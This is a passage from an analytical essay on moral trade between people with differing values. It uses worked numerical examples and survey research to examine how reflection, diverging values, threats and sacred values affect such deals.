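| Agree first to share everything equally | √80 ≈ 8.9 | √80 ≈ 8.9 | 8.9 |

Before they know the answer, both groups gain by agreeing to share. Once they know it, sharing would take the winner from 12 to 8.9, and the loser has nothing to offer that would make up for the difference. Each group would give up to 16 of its 80 units to delay the answer until they had agreed, because the remaining 64 units would still be worth 8. The loss of this deal is worth regretting, since both groups care about the same things before and after the answer.

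They can avoid the loss by agreeing to share before they reflect. Hirshleifer found that public information does not cause this kind of loss if people have already traded to protect themselves. It can even do good by redirecting production. If reflection also taught both groups how to get 25 percent more from each unit, reflecting first would be as good for them as sharing and never reflecting. Agreeing to share and then reflecting would be better than either. Gaballo and Ordonez describe a similar tradeoff in *The Two Faces of Information*. Public information helps people protect themselves but weakens the market for insurance. Where that market protects them better, even free and precise information can do more harm than good.

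An agreement to share would be hard to arrange if one group had already reflected in secret. That group would sign only if it expected the answer to go against it, so the other group would treat its willingness to sign as a warning, as in Milgrom and Stokey's bet. The parties would also need to agree on what counts as an answer. Hirshleifer contrasts the weather, which everyone eventually sees, with facts that stay hidden until someone investigates. Moral questions are more like the hidden facts. A contract could refer to the verdict of a particular AI system, but the groups might disagree about which system to use.

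### Whether a moral conclusion is like a fire

An insurance payout is useful to someone whose house burns down because they still want somewhere to live. Hirshleifer's model similarly assumes that people value things the same way whatever happens. The hospital and forest groups fit this model because the answer changes what they own but not what they want. Other moral conclusions would change what people want, including what they would want from a payout.

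Suppose two groups, each with 100 units of resources, are waiting to learn whether insects matter morally, and the odds are even. If insects do matter, there is so much suffering to prevent that each group would value any amount of resources twice as highly. Each group would therefore like to have more resources if insects matter, in exchange for having fewer if they don't. Ideally, it would have 160 units if they matter and 40 if they don't, which would raise its average value from 15 to about 15.8. But both groups want more in the same case, so neither will sell to the other. Insurers have the same problem with an earthquake that strikes all their customers at once.

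If both groups came to hold the same impartial aims, they would no longer need insurance, because neither would care which group held the resources. They would then lose nothing they still valued by learning the answer early.

Victoria might want insurance against concluding that animals don't matter. If her goal is to do whatever is best, she should ask for a payout she can spend on whatever she then believes in. But if her goal is to help animals, she has reason to arrange for the payout to go to them whatever she later thinks.

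A single person can face the same problem. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd imagines a donor who is 60 percent confident in a moral theory that favours global health and 40 percent confident in one that favours future generations. Lloyd argues that she should split her money 60 to 40, as if each theory owned a share. Suppose a donation's score on each theory is the square root of the percentage that goes to its favoured cause. The split scores about 7.7 on the health theory and 6.3 on the other. If she first reflected until she settled on one theory, then gave everything to its cause, the average scores would be only 6 and 4.

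By both measures, she should avoid learning the answer, just as the hospital and forest groups should before they agree to share. But she wants to give her money to the right cause. Once she knows which theory is correct, a low score on the mistaken one is no reason for regret. Lloyd also warns against treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, because a response that is irrational for one may be rational for the other. The loss of insurance matters most when the people who lose the argument still have their own projects to fund, as the forest or hospital group would.

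### Paying for what might happen anyway

The prospect of reflection can prevent a deal before anyone has changed their mind. In a deal lasting one year, Victoria could accept up to a 60 percent chance that Paul would have given up meat anyway. Ord warns that counterfactual trust is harder to maintain over long periods, because it is hard to predict what someone would otherwise be doing years later.

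Suppose Paul has a 5 percent chance each year of becoming vegetarian for good without a deal. The chance that he would still be eating meat in year *n* is then 0.95 to the power *n*. Victoria can expect to gain from the deal in any year when this chance is above 40 percent, which it is for the first 17 years. If AI-assisted reflection raised his yearly chance of converting to 20 percent, she could expect to gain only in the first four. A fixed ten-year contract would gain her about 36 in total at the 5 percent rate, but would leave her about 4 worse off at the 20 percent rate.

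Ord advises keeping such deals short, perhaps a year, and making them with friends or people of known character whose honest judgement the other party can trust. Contract law can't help much, because a court can check whether Paul ate meat but not whether he would have without the deal. Paul may not know either, especially if an AI is about to show him arguments he has never heard.

A high chance of conversion doesn't always end the deal, because Victoria can offer less. If she puts the chance at 70 percent, the full donation is too expensive, but half the donation costs her 2 for an expected benefit of 3. Paul needs at least three eighths of the donation to make up for changing his diet, so no offer can satisfy them both once she puts the chance above 85 percent. If she then offers nothing and Paul converts, she has avoided paying for a change he made anyway, but if he doesn't convert, they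 have both missed a deal that would have benefited them.

An AI that could predict the results of Paul's reflection would help Victoria. With even odds of conversion, paying him regardless gains her 1 on average, while paying only when he would otherwise keep eating meat gains her 3. But Paul would no longer receive donations for a change he would have made anyway. He therefore has a reason to keep his reflection private, or to avoid arguments about animals as long as she is willing to pay.

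The blog post *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) compares this problem to extortion. A homeowner by the sea asks a neighbour for money in return for not adding a second storey that would block the neighbour's view. If the homeowner really wants the extra storey but the neighbour values the view more, a payment can benefit both. But the neighbour can't tell whether the homeowner drew up the plan just to get paid. People who eat meat only in the hope of being paid to stop create the same doubt. Ord doubts that such incentives could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they believed did more harm than good, though they would then lose the honest deals as well.

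Donors face a similar uncertainty when they choose a charity. If another donor would have given Oxfam the $2,000 it needed, Rebecca and Christopher's gift frees that donor's money for something else. According to the post, this does little harm when donors share the same values, but more when people with very different views support the same charity. If the other donor then gave the $2,000 to gun rights, Christopher might have done better to let his and Rebecca's opposing gifts cancel out.

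## When reflection drives values further apart

Reflection may leave people with less in common. The effect on trade depends on whether they come to care about different things or to want opposite things.

### Caring about different things

Suppose Victoria and Paul start out caring equally about animals and the poor, and each has $1,000 to give away. Victoria's employer matches gifts to poverty charities, and Paul's matches gifts to animal charities. Victoria therefore gives to the poor and Paul gives to animals, so each cause receives $2,000 without any need for a deal.

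After reflecting, Victoria cares only about animals and Paul only about the poor. Without a deal, each gives to their own cause, which gets $1,000 because neither employer matches the gift. If they agree to give to each other's cause, each cause gets $2,000. Divergence has created a gain of $1,000 for each of them, but the charities receive only what they would have received if neither had changed, and half that if the deal falls through.

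New concern for distant people can create trade too. Pelc imagines that Norwegians at first care about labour standards only in Norway, and are content to import cheap goods from Brazil, where standards are lower. As they grow richer, they start to care about Brazilian workers as well. Norway could then offer Brazil better access to its market in return for higher standards. That would be a gain by Norwegians' new values, but those values also make them unhappy with a situation they used to accept. Ordinary trade may also shrink, because some Norwegians will object to the cheap goods.

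People can also drift apart in how strongly they hold a value they share. In 1987, the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia protected areas of the Amazon in return. Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since. When the two sides' levels of concern move apart, the gains can grow or shrink, depending on which side changes. Suppose a farmer can earn $100 by clearing a piece of forest, and saving it is worth $60 to the farmer and $70 to a donor. The farmer needs $40 to leave the trees standing, so there is a gain of $30 to share. If the donor's figure rises to $90, the gain grows to $50. If the farmer's figure falls to $40 instead, the two figures are also $30 apart, but the farmer now needs $60 and the gain shrinks to $10.

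### Wanting opposite things

Tomasik describes a person's values as a list of weights, one for each thing they might care about. The score of a change in the world is the sum of its effects, each multiplied by its weight. Rebecca might give gun rights a weight of 1 and Christopher might give them −1, while both give poverty relief 0.3. A change that only strengthens gun rights then pleases her as much as it displeases him, and a change that only relieves poverty scores above zero for both.

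Two people can always find some change they would both welcome, unless their weights point in exactly opposite directions. One way to find it is to scale their lists of weights so that the squares in each list have the same total, then add the lists together. For Rebecca and Christopher, the weights on guns cancel and the weights on poverty relief add up to 0.6. To trade, they also need the means to make such a change.

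In the model of hybrid goods, each party gains 2*h* − 1 − *s*, where *h* is the value of some third use of the money and *s* is now negative because each dislikes the other's project.

| Value of the other's use (*s*) | Value of the third use (*h*) | No deal | Deal | Gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | None |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

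In the first row, the parties are indifferent to each other's projects, and a third use that is 40 percent as good as their favourites is not worth agreeing on. In the second, each has come to dislike the other's project half as much as it likes its own. Agreeing on the same third use now gains each party 0.3 but leaves it with only 0.8, less than the 1 it had when it was indifferent and made no deal. By the values they held before reflecting, the deal leaves each party 0.2 worse off.

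The third row is like the dispute over the gun bill, in which the two gifts cancel out. In the last row, there is no third use that both parties value, so they have nothing to gain from a deal unless each hates the other's project more than it likes its own. If *s* were −1.5, each would have −0.5 without a deal, and both would gain by agreeing to spend nothing.

Rivalry can produce the same opposition. Forethought gives the example of people who want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have. If two rivals each build a thousand, neither is ahead. They could agree to build ten each and still be level, then use the resources they save for something else they value.

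Opposed campaigns rarely cancel out exactly. Ord notes that the two sides of a gun debate might leave the public better informed, which both would welcome, or make political culture more partisan, which neither would. He expects these side effects to be worth only a small fraction of the money donated to the campaigns, so in many cases a compromise charity would still do better.

Opponents may also care about different parts of the issue that divides them. Tomasik imagines a robotics company that trains its robots with a very effective method that makes them suffer. Campaigners want to ban the method, but the two sides settle on a law that allows it only when the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. Suppose every use causes equal suffering, and a tenth of the uses bring 70 percent of the benefit. If the committee allows only those uses, the company keeps 70 percent of the benefit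 and the campaigners prevent 90 percent of the suffering. With even odds of winning outright, each side could have expected only 50 percent of what it wanted.

When two sides have opposed aims, better information is also less certain to help both. Tomasik gives the example of a terrorist group that corrects its mistakes about weapons, which is bad for the government it is fighting. An AI that improved both sides' reasoning could therefore leave one of them worse off.

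### When separate disputes merge into one

According to Pelc, when politics becomes polarised, opponents move further apart on a given issue, and issues that used to be separate line up along a single divide. Pelc calls the second change "dimensional collapse". One conservative might once have cared intensely about economic freedom but held moderate social views, while another held strict social views but cared about conservation. Such combinations become rarer when people treat party loyalty as part of their identity. Even beliefs that began outside politics, such as those about vaccination, come to follow party lines.

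Suppose two neighbours, a conservative and a liberal, disagree about a local tax and about draining a wetland. Each has an even chance of winning either dispute. The table shows how much each stands to gain or lose in each dispute. In the swap, the conservative gets their way on the tax and the liberal on the wetland.

| Situation | Conservative's stake in the tax | Conservative's stake in the wetland | Liberal's stake in the tax | Liberal's stake in the wetland | Gain for each from the swap |
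|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate issues | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Separate issues, stronger feelings | 20 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Merged issues | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Stronger feelings double the gain from the swap, but each neighbour would also lose twice as much if the other won both disputes. When the issues merge, each neighbour cares as much in total as in the first row, but giving way on one issue hurts exactly as much as winning the other helps.

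People who can no longer trade one issue for another need a cause outside their dispute. Pelc searched the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, for the opinions with the weakest links to party, and found that they concerned the conservation of nature and the health and welfare of people and animals. A Democrat and a Republican might therefore agree to redirect their political donations to an animal shelter or a public park, though they have fewer such options as more causes become partisan.

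Pelc suspects that recommendation algorithms contribute to the collapse by showing people more of what they already favour. An AI might counteract it by asking the conservative how much the wetland matters, setting aside who else wants to save it. If the answer were still 2, the swap would be possible again. Reflection could also lead the neighbours to derive all their views from a single principle, but that would prevent the swap only if the principle made the two issues equally important.

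### Dividing the cosmos

In Forethought's division of the cosmos, a majority who want a common-sense utopia get the Milky Way, and a minority of total utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies. This division depends on the majority's values being satiable.

Suppose a billion galaxies are within reach, and the majority starts with 99 percent of each one. The majority places 99.5 percent of its value on the Milky Way and 0.5 percent on all the other galaxies combined. The utilitarians value every galaxy equally. The table shows how good each arrangement is for each group, as a percentage of the best future that group could have.

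| Arrangement | Majority | Utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Each group keeps its original share | 99% | 1% |
| The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take the rest | 99.5% | Almost 100% |

The majority gains slightly, and the utilitarians gain almost a hundredfold. The majority could also bargain to keep half of the other galaxies, in which case it would score 99.75 percent and the utilitarians would still score about 50 percent.

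The division fails if the majority can't tolerate what the utilitarians build. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote Forethought's essay, describes people who would be satisfied if their own region went well and the rest of the future contained nothing they found morally repugnant. Suppose the majority's score would fall by 10 points if utilitarian societies filled the other galaxies. The division would then be worth 89.5 to the majority, compared with 98.9 if each group kept its original share, so the majority would refuse. The utilitarians could try to save the deal by leaving out whatever the majority found most repugnant.

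Moorhouse thinks people who want the future to stay recognisably human may also be able to compromise with people who think a great future would have to be radically different.

### When both sides' values become linear

Now suppose reflection convinces the majority that two good societies are twice as good as one, however many already exist. Every galaxy then matters to them as much as the Milky Way. The utilitarians have only galaxies to offer, and one group could gain galaxies only at the other's expense. The utilitarians therefore stay at 1 percent instead of rising to almost 100. The deal disappears because the majority can no longer be satisfied with a small share of the resources, even though the two groups' ideas of a good society are no further apart than before.

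The timing of the bargain therefore matters. William MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that people who bargained now might get most of what they want from goods they would soon have enough of, but would be much harder to satisfy once they were very rich. If the majority agreed to the division before reflecting, the utilitarians would get their galaxies, but by the values the majority later reached, it would have given up almost everything and received very little in return.

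Linear values need not be altruistic. Forethought mentions people who might want galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. It guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with approximately linear values as in the whole population.

Two groups with linear values could still gain from a hybrid good, but this becomes harder as their ideals become more specific. Suppose one group wants as much music as possible and another wants as much mathematics as possible. At first, each thinks a society of musical mathematicians would be 90 percent as good as its own favourite, so a deal would gain each of them 0.8. After reflection, the first group decides it wants one particular musical experience, produced in whichever kind of mind uses the least energy. The second decides it wants only proofs, produced by machines that devote no resources to music.

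Any compromise now has to divide energy between the two tasks. An even split would make *h* equal to 0.5, which is no better than each group keeping its own unit of resources. Sharing some equipment might raise *h* to 0.55. With *s* at 0, the gain would then be 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1. Bargaining would wipe out that gain if it used up a little more than 9 percent of the resources.

Sometimes resources spent on one ideal can also partly serve the other. In an example from Tomasik, one side wants as many paperclips as possible and the other as many staples, but staples can be designed with paperclips inside. Suppose the paperclip side has 2 units of resources and the staple side has 1, and each unit of staples can hold half a unit of paperclips without using extra resources. The paperclip side could give the staple side half a unit of resources in return for putting paperclips in all the staples.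 It would end up with 2.25 units of paperclips instead of 2, and the staple side would have 1.5 units of staples instead of 1.

Large groups with linear values can also gain by funding something they all value a little. Forethought notes that complete divergence would make this impossible, because people would have no goals in common. If values diverge only partially, such a deal could harm some people. Suppose that in the society of a million people, 600,000 value each unit of a good at 0.001 and the other 400,000 come to dislike it just as much. If the supporters all fund it, each of them gets 600 instead of 1. Each opponent gets 1 from their own private good but loses 600, ending up at −599. They would have had 1 if the supporters had not cooperated.

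### Small differences that leave nothing to trade

Annie and Bob, who worship different gods, have less to trade with each other than with Claudia, an environmentalist. Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences" effect. Annie and Bob seem identical if people's values are listed under just two headings, worship and nature, but they have nothing in common if each god has a separate heading.

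Suppose Annie and Bob share a faith, and each has one unit of resources to spend on temples. Annie values his temples as much as her own, so she gets 2 units of value without any deal. Bob then reflects and changes his mind. The table shows how this affects Annie, assuming that she doesn't care about his new projects and that each of them would find a temple in a protected forest 90 percent as good as their favourite project.

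| What Bob now values | Annie's value without a deal | Annie's value with the best deal |
|---|---|---|
| Worship of the same god | 2 | 2 |
| Worship of a different god | 1 | No deal possible |
| Nature | 1 | 1.8 |

Annie's values stay the same throughout, so she can compare the results directly. She loses more if Bob converts to a closely related faith than if he gives up religion for environmentalism, because only as an environmentalist would he have a use for something she wants.

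If Annie and Bob each came to see the other's worship as idolatry, and valued it at −0.5, each would be left with 0.5. They might then agree to fund a hospital that each valued at 0.4 per unit, as in the second row of the earlier table, which would give each of them 0.8. Both would gain from this trade, but each would have less than half of what they had when they shared a faith.

### Differences that still permit trade

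Forethought expects technologically advanced groups to keep trading because they differ over the type and location of resources they want, as well as over timing and risk. For example, one group might want rocky planets to live on while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. A group that prizes the solar system could also trade with one that does not mind where its resources are.

Two groups with linear values can still gain from trade if they need different types of resources. Tomasik suggests that a group that wanted to make paperclips would need planets with iron and carbon, while a group that wanted to simulate flourishing lives would need stars for energy. Suppose each group has ten stars and ten planets, and values each unit of the type it needs at 1 and each unit of the other type at 0.2. Each group's holdings are then worth 12 to it. If the paperclip group trades all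 its stars for all the other group's planets, each group's holdings are worth 20 to it.

Groups can also gain from trade when they differ in patience. Suppose one group values resources 2 percent less for each year it has to wait, and another doesn't mind waiting. To the impatient group, a unit that arrives in a century is worth about 0.13 units now, so 5 such units are worth about 0.66. It would gain by giving up those 5 units in return for 1 unit now, and the patient group would end up with five times what it gave. Forethought suggests that patient groups might come to control more of the future through trade.

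Attitudes to risk matter because it may be impossible to tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious group might trade its claims on ten galaxies, each with an even chance of being empty, for four that are certainly empty. A group that cared only about the average outcome would accept, because it would give up four empty galaxies and could expect to get five.

Reflection could remove most of these differences if it made everyone more impartial. Groups that cared equally about all places and times would have no reason to trade over location or timing. If they also had linear values and wanted the highest average result, they would treat risk the same way. Only differences over the type of resource would remain. This fits Forethought's view that gains are especially unlikely between groups that have linear values and do not discount the future.

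MacAskill expects most of this bargaining to happen before people have spread widely through space, so they would be trading claims to resources nobody had reached yet. Tomasik also thinks agreement would be easiest before anyone leaves. A message from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would take 55 million years to reach the centre, and the parties would struggle to check whether distant settlers had kept their promises. They could assign each group a region, or agree on one compromise plan and spread it everywhere, which would stop anyone from settling more than their share. But values might keep diverging in galaxies that were out of contact, and eventually lead to conflict.

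### Threats

Diverging values can create opportunities for extortion as well as trade. In Forethought's example, Alice demands resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals, which Bob cares about. She can make this threat because she is indifferent to animals. If she cared about them as much as Bob does, she would be putting at risk something she values too.

MacAskill considers what would happen if people spent 1 percent of all resources on carrying out threats. If bad things matter as much as good things, even the worst threats would reduce the value of the future by only 2 percentage points, one for the good those resources could have done and one for the harm they do instead. If bad things matter 100 times as much, the harm from that 1 percent outweighs all the good the other 99 percent can do, and the future is worse than nothing.

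Some moral views give bad things much more weight than good ones. On others, there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad. Harm may also take fewer resources to produce than an equal amount of good. MacAskill estimates that bad things matter about 4 to 10 times as much, allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right.

Even these lower weights could cancel out a small gain from trade. With a hybrid good worth 0.55, the group that wants music gets 55 percent of the best it could do with everyone's resources, up from 50 percent without a deal. Suppose bargaining also leads others to spend 1 percent of all resources on the harms this group hates most. If bad things matter 4 times as much as good things, the group ends up with about 50.5 percent. If they matter 10 times as much, it ends up with about 44.5 percent and would have done better without bargaining. The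 utilitarians who gained almost all the galaxies could suffer the same harm and still end up with nearly 90 percent, up from 1 percent before the deal.

Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out, because victims may hand over their resources. Forethought suggests that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could then lose most of what they own to people with fewer scruples.

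Most legal systems forbid extortion, but MacAskill points out that they usually set a high threshold for harm. Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money on the grounds that he will otherwise be sad, even if this distresses her. Existing laws allow some threats that would destroy a great deal of value. MacAskill takes this as a sign that an objective line may be very hard to draw. Forethought also doubts that groups with different values would necessarily accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last if they did.

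## Convictions that forbid bargaining

How much people's values differ does not determine whether they will trade. In their original bargain, Victoria stood to gain 6 and Paul 5. If Victoria came to think that nobody should bargain over animals' lives, she might turn Paul down, even though she valued his diet as much as before.

Someone who dislikes haggling may still trade if the terms are good enough, whereas someone with a hardened conviction against it would refuse any offer. If haggling took 2 off Victoria's score, she would still gain 4. If it took off 7, she would refuse the original terms, but Paul could win her over by asking for only half the donation, which would leave each of them 1 better off.

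Disputes can continue for decades despite large potential gains. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) reports a 2022 survey of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis. Each person ranked eight possible peace deals and the status quo. The deals combined changes from a list of eight, such as freezing settlement building or dividing water differently, which allows 256 deals in all. The paper estimates that, on average, both publics preferred 55 of these to the status quo. But this estimate assumes that people will accept a loss on one issue for a gain on another. Someone who would never share Jerusalem doesn't fit that assumption, and an average can hide many such people.

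### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues call a value sacred when a community treats it as having "infinite or transcendental significance" that rules out trading it for ordinary things. *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009) lists health, human organs and the protection of one's children as examples. A taboo trade-off exchanges something sacred for something ordinary, usually money. In one of Tetlock's experiments, people who considered a trade in body parts were angrier than people who considered paying a house cleaner. They were also more willing to cut off contact with anyone who would allow the trade.

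People can refuse a moral trade on at least three grounds. One is that they may believe that what the other side asks them to do is wrong. Victoria might refuse to eat a single steak, even if eating it would persuade ten other people to become vegetarian. Paul, her trading partner, can avoid the problem by asking for something else, such as a donation.

They may also think that getting something in return corrupts an otherwise good act. Victoria might be willing to help the poor and want Paul to give up meat, but feel that exchanging one for the other degrades both. Ord suggests that a virtual currency exchangeable only for moral services might ease this kind of worry.

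Finally, they may refuse to do anything that helps an opponent. Rebecca might agree that $2,000 for Oxfam is better than two gifts that cancel out, but turn it down because Christopher would be pleased too. A website that matched donors anonymously might make the deal easier for her to accept.

### Which deals a deontologist can accept

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results. Many accept side constraints, limits that a person must not cross whatever the benefit. A deontologist can't agree to cross one of these limits as part of a trade, but Ord points out that none of his examples requires this. In Victoria and Paul's deal, for instance, she gives money and he eats vegetables.

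A deontologist may still see less point in trading. If Victoria's main duty is not to eat animals herself, changing Paul's diet matters less to her. Ord doubts that she could consider the change worthless, because someone who avoids meat to spare animals presumably cares at least a little whether other people hurt them.

She might also object that Paul's vegetarianism has no moral worth if he does it only for the donations. Ord replies that persuading him could still have moral worth for her. He adds that societies already give people non-moral reasons to behave well, for example by threatening murderers with prison.

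Side constraints can even make trade easier. Someone who believes they must not lie, even to prevent suffering, might think it acceptable to persuade someone else to. A person who never breaks promises is also a safer trading partner than a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results and may think it right to abandon a deal that nobody can enforce.

### How many people would accept a moral trade

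Pelc offered hypothetical moral trades to about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. In the first of two experiments, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give to their own side of a dispute, while someone else planned to give $100 to the other side. A friend then suggested that they both give the money to a charity they liked instead, such as a children's hospital. The trade was accepted by 86.2 percent of respondents when the donations were for political parties, and by 73 percent when they were for pro-choice and pro-life organisations.

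Pelc designed the second experiment to make the deal less attractive. It ran in the last days of the campaign, included only Democrats and Republicans, and replaced the charity with public parks. Even so, 83 percent of the 2,139 respondents accepted. Pelc also varied how committed the opponent was.

| Respondent | Accepted with a moderate opponent | Accepted with a strongly committed opponent |
|---|---|---|
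| Moderate partisan | 89% | 87% |
| Strong partisan | 77% | 79% |

Strong partisans were less willing to trade, but the opponent's commitment made almost no difference. Pelc suggests that two effects may have cancelled out, because a committed opponent gives up more but is also more unpleasant to deal with. A simpler explanation is that $100 helps a rival party equally whether a moderate or a strong partisan donates it.

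Pelc's formula for the value of the deal suggests that fear of being cheated is one reason for strong partisans' reluctance. The formula assumes that a dollar to the other party is as bad as a dollar to one's own party is good, so the two planned gifts cancel out for moderates and strong partisans alike, and both gain the same amount by redirecting them. But strong partisans gain more by cheating. Suppose a dollar to charity is worth 0.5 to a donor, so that an honest deal is worth 100. If the other person keeps the deal and the donor secretly gives to the party, the donor gets 150 if a dollar to the party is worth 1, and 550 if it is worth 5. Strong partisans who expect their opponents to feel as they do therefore have good reason to worry about being cheated.

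Pelc also asked everyone in the first experiment, including those who accepted, for their main concern about the deal.

| Main concern | Deals over party donations | Deals over abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
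| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Distrust was the most common concern on both issues, though it was slightly less common for abortion than for party donations. But 29 percent of people had one of the two moral objections to deals over abortion, compared with 18 percent for party donations. This suggests that moral objections account for much of the greater resistance to deals over abortion.

Before seeing the deal, some respondents read that members of Congress often agree to vote for each other's bills. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal and respondents more willing to trade, but it made them less willing. They may have disapproved of such deals in Congress, or the comparison may have reminded them of their objections to trading on principles. The effect was clear among respondents who leaned towards deontology and close to zero among those who leaned towards consequentialism.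 However, few respondents leaned towards consequentialism, and the margin of error for them was wide enough to include an effect as large as the deontologists'.

The evidence that moral reasoning affects willingness to trade is weak. Pelc's introduction describes consequentialists as significantly more open to trade, but the first experiment found only a marginal difference and the second found none. The evidence on religion is stronger. In the second experiment, atheists were more willing to trade than other people, and believers were less willing the more important religion was to them. In the first experiment, the difference between believers and non-believers fell just short of statistical significance.

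Pelc also tested whether a successful trade makes people more tolerant. Before answering questions about the other party, half the respondents in the second experiment learned that their opponent had accepted the deal. They were slightly more tolerant than the rest, but the difference was not significant. Pelc is more hopeful about this effect in the later version of the paper.

### Why better offers can make people angrier

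Pelc's respondents only had to redirect a donation. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about giving up things that many of them held sacred. All opposed these compromises, and the researchers classed respondents as absolutists if they would reject a compromise however much it benefited their people. Absolutists made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and around 80 percent of the refugees.

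Each person considered a hypothetical peace deal in one of three forms. The first contained only the painful compromise, the second added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. The table shows one example for each group.

| Group | Compromise | Added payment | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
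| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to Israel | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

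The added benefit made non-absolutists less opposed to the deal, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, even when the benefit was a life free of violence instead of money. Symbolic concessions, by contrast, roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would succeed.

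This finding complicates the advice that each side should offer whatever it minds giving up least. In Victoria and Paul's narrower deal, Paul gave up chicken and pork because he would hardly miss them. In these experiments, people became less angry when their opponents gave up something that mattered greatly to those opponents, even though the concession was designed to bring no practical benefit.

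The experiments are limited as evidence about trade because the deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured anger and support for violence instead of whether people would accept the deals. They also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to confirm an effect in the predicted direction.

Follow-up studies found the same reaction elsewhere, but not on every issue. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* reports that Ginges and Atran found it among students at Islamic schools in Indonesia, who became less willing to compromise over sharia when offered a material incentive. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians online. About 14 percent of those asked about nuclear energy said that Iran should not give it up whatever the benefits. Adding either $40 billion or a threat of sanctions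 to a proposed deal made this group less approving of it and led them to expect more public anger. A similar share held the same view about nuclear weapons, but rewards and threats had no significant effect on them. That group had only 75 people, so the experiment might have missed a modest effect. The studies in Indonesia and Iran shared researchers with the original one, so they are not independent replications.

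### When people can afford to refuse

Some people compromise on a sacred value when they would lose too much by refusing. Tenbrunsel and colleagues had 212 business students negotiate as either a logging company or a Native American tribe that considered the forest sacred. A focus on sacred issues led to more failed negotiations, lower joint gains and worse opinions of the other side, but only when both sides believed they had a strong alternative to a deal. They call issues "pseudo-sacred" if people refuse to trade them only when they can do without a deal.

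A person who gives way under pressure may still have held their conviction sincerely. Suppose loggers will cut down all four of a tribe's sacred groves if talks fail, but will spare three if the tribe gives up one. Agreeing would protect more sacred land than refusing. If the tribe could save all four groves in court, it would have no such reason to compromise.

If advanced AI made people richer and more secure, more of them could refuse trades on principle without hardship. Potential gains from moral trade might then go unrealised more often, even if nobody's moral views had changed.

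### What reflection could do to a refusal

Reflection could lead someone to abandon a refusal. Under questioning from an AI, Victoria might realise that she was only holding out for better terms. Or she might notice that her reasons for refusing are confused. She says that nothing can be weighed against an animal's life, but each year she gives the poor $100 that could have helped animals. Refusing Paul's offer also protects no animals, because he will go on eating them. Tenbrunsel and colleagues describe an experiment by Baron and Leshner in which people became more willing to compromise on protected values after thinking of cases where the benefits would outweigh the harms.

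Reflection could also give Victoria better reasons to refuse. Pelc notes that followers of Kant might object to moral trade because they want others to act on the right principle, which a bargain cannot ensure. They could also defend it, because a deal that each party freely chooses respects their capacity to decide for themselves. Victoria might find either argument convincing.

She might also conclude that a reputation for paying invites abuse. Each honest deal gains her 6, but she loses 4 whenever she pays someone who started eating meat only to be paid to stop. If more than 60 percent of the offers came from such people, she would do better to refuse every offer. Those people would then have no reason to start eating meat. Her refusal would be principled, but she would not need it if an AI could reliably identify the honest offers.

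Because both people must be willing to trade, a modest rise in refusals can prevent many deals. If 10 percent of people refuse on principle, 81 percent of randomly matched pairs can still trade. If reflection raised the share who refuse to 30 percent, only 49 percent of pairs could trade, and the average gain per deal would have to rise by about 65 percent to make up for the lost deals. Agreements among large groups are even more vulnerable. A contract to fund a moral public good that needs signatures from 90 percent of people must fail if more than 10 percent refuse.

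### Telling a principle from a bargaining position

People who refuse for different reasons should react differently when the offer or the situation changes.

| Change | Someone holding out for better terms | Someone who is confused | Someone with a settled principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger payment | Becomes more willing | May not change | Still refuses, and may become angrier |
| A private offer that is clearly final | Accepts if it is good enough | Still refuses | Still refuses |
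| Examples of similar trade-offs they already make | Does not change | Becomes more willing | Explains why those cases are different |

The absolutists' anger at larger payments is evidence that they were not just holding out for more money, but it doesn't show whether their refusal would survive careful thought. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people with strong convictions to reflect with an AI, reflect alone or do neither, and then offer everyone real deals several weeks later, with different payments, concessions and opponents. The delay would help separate people who had changed their minds from people who had briefly deferred to the AI.

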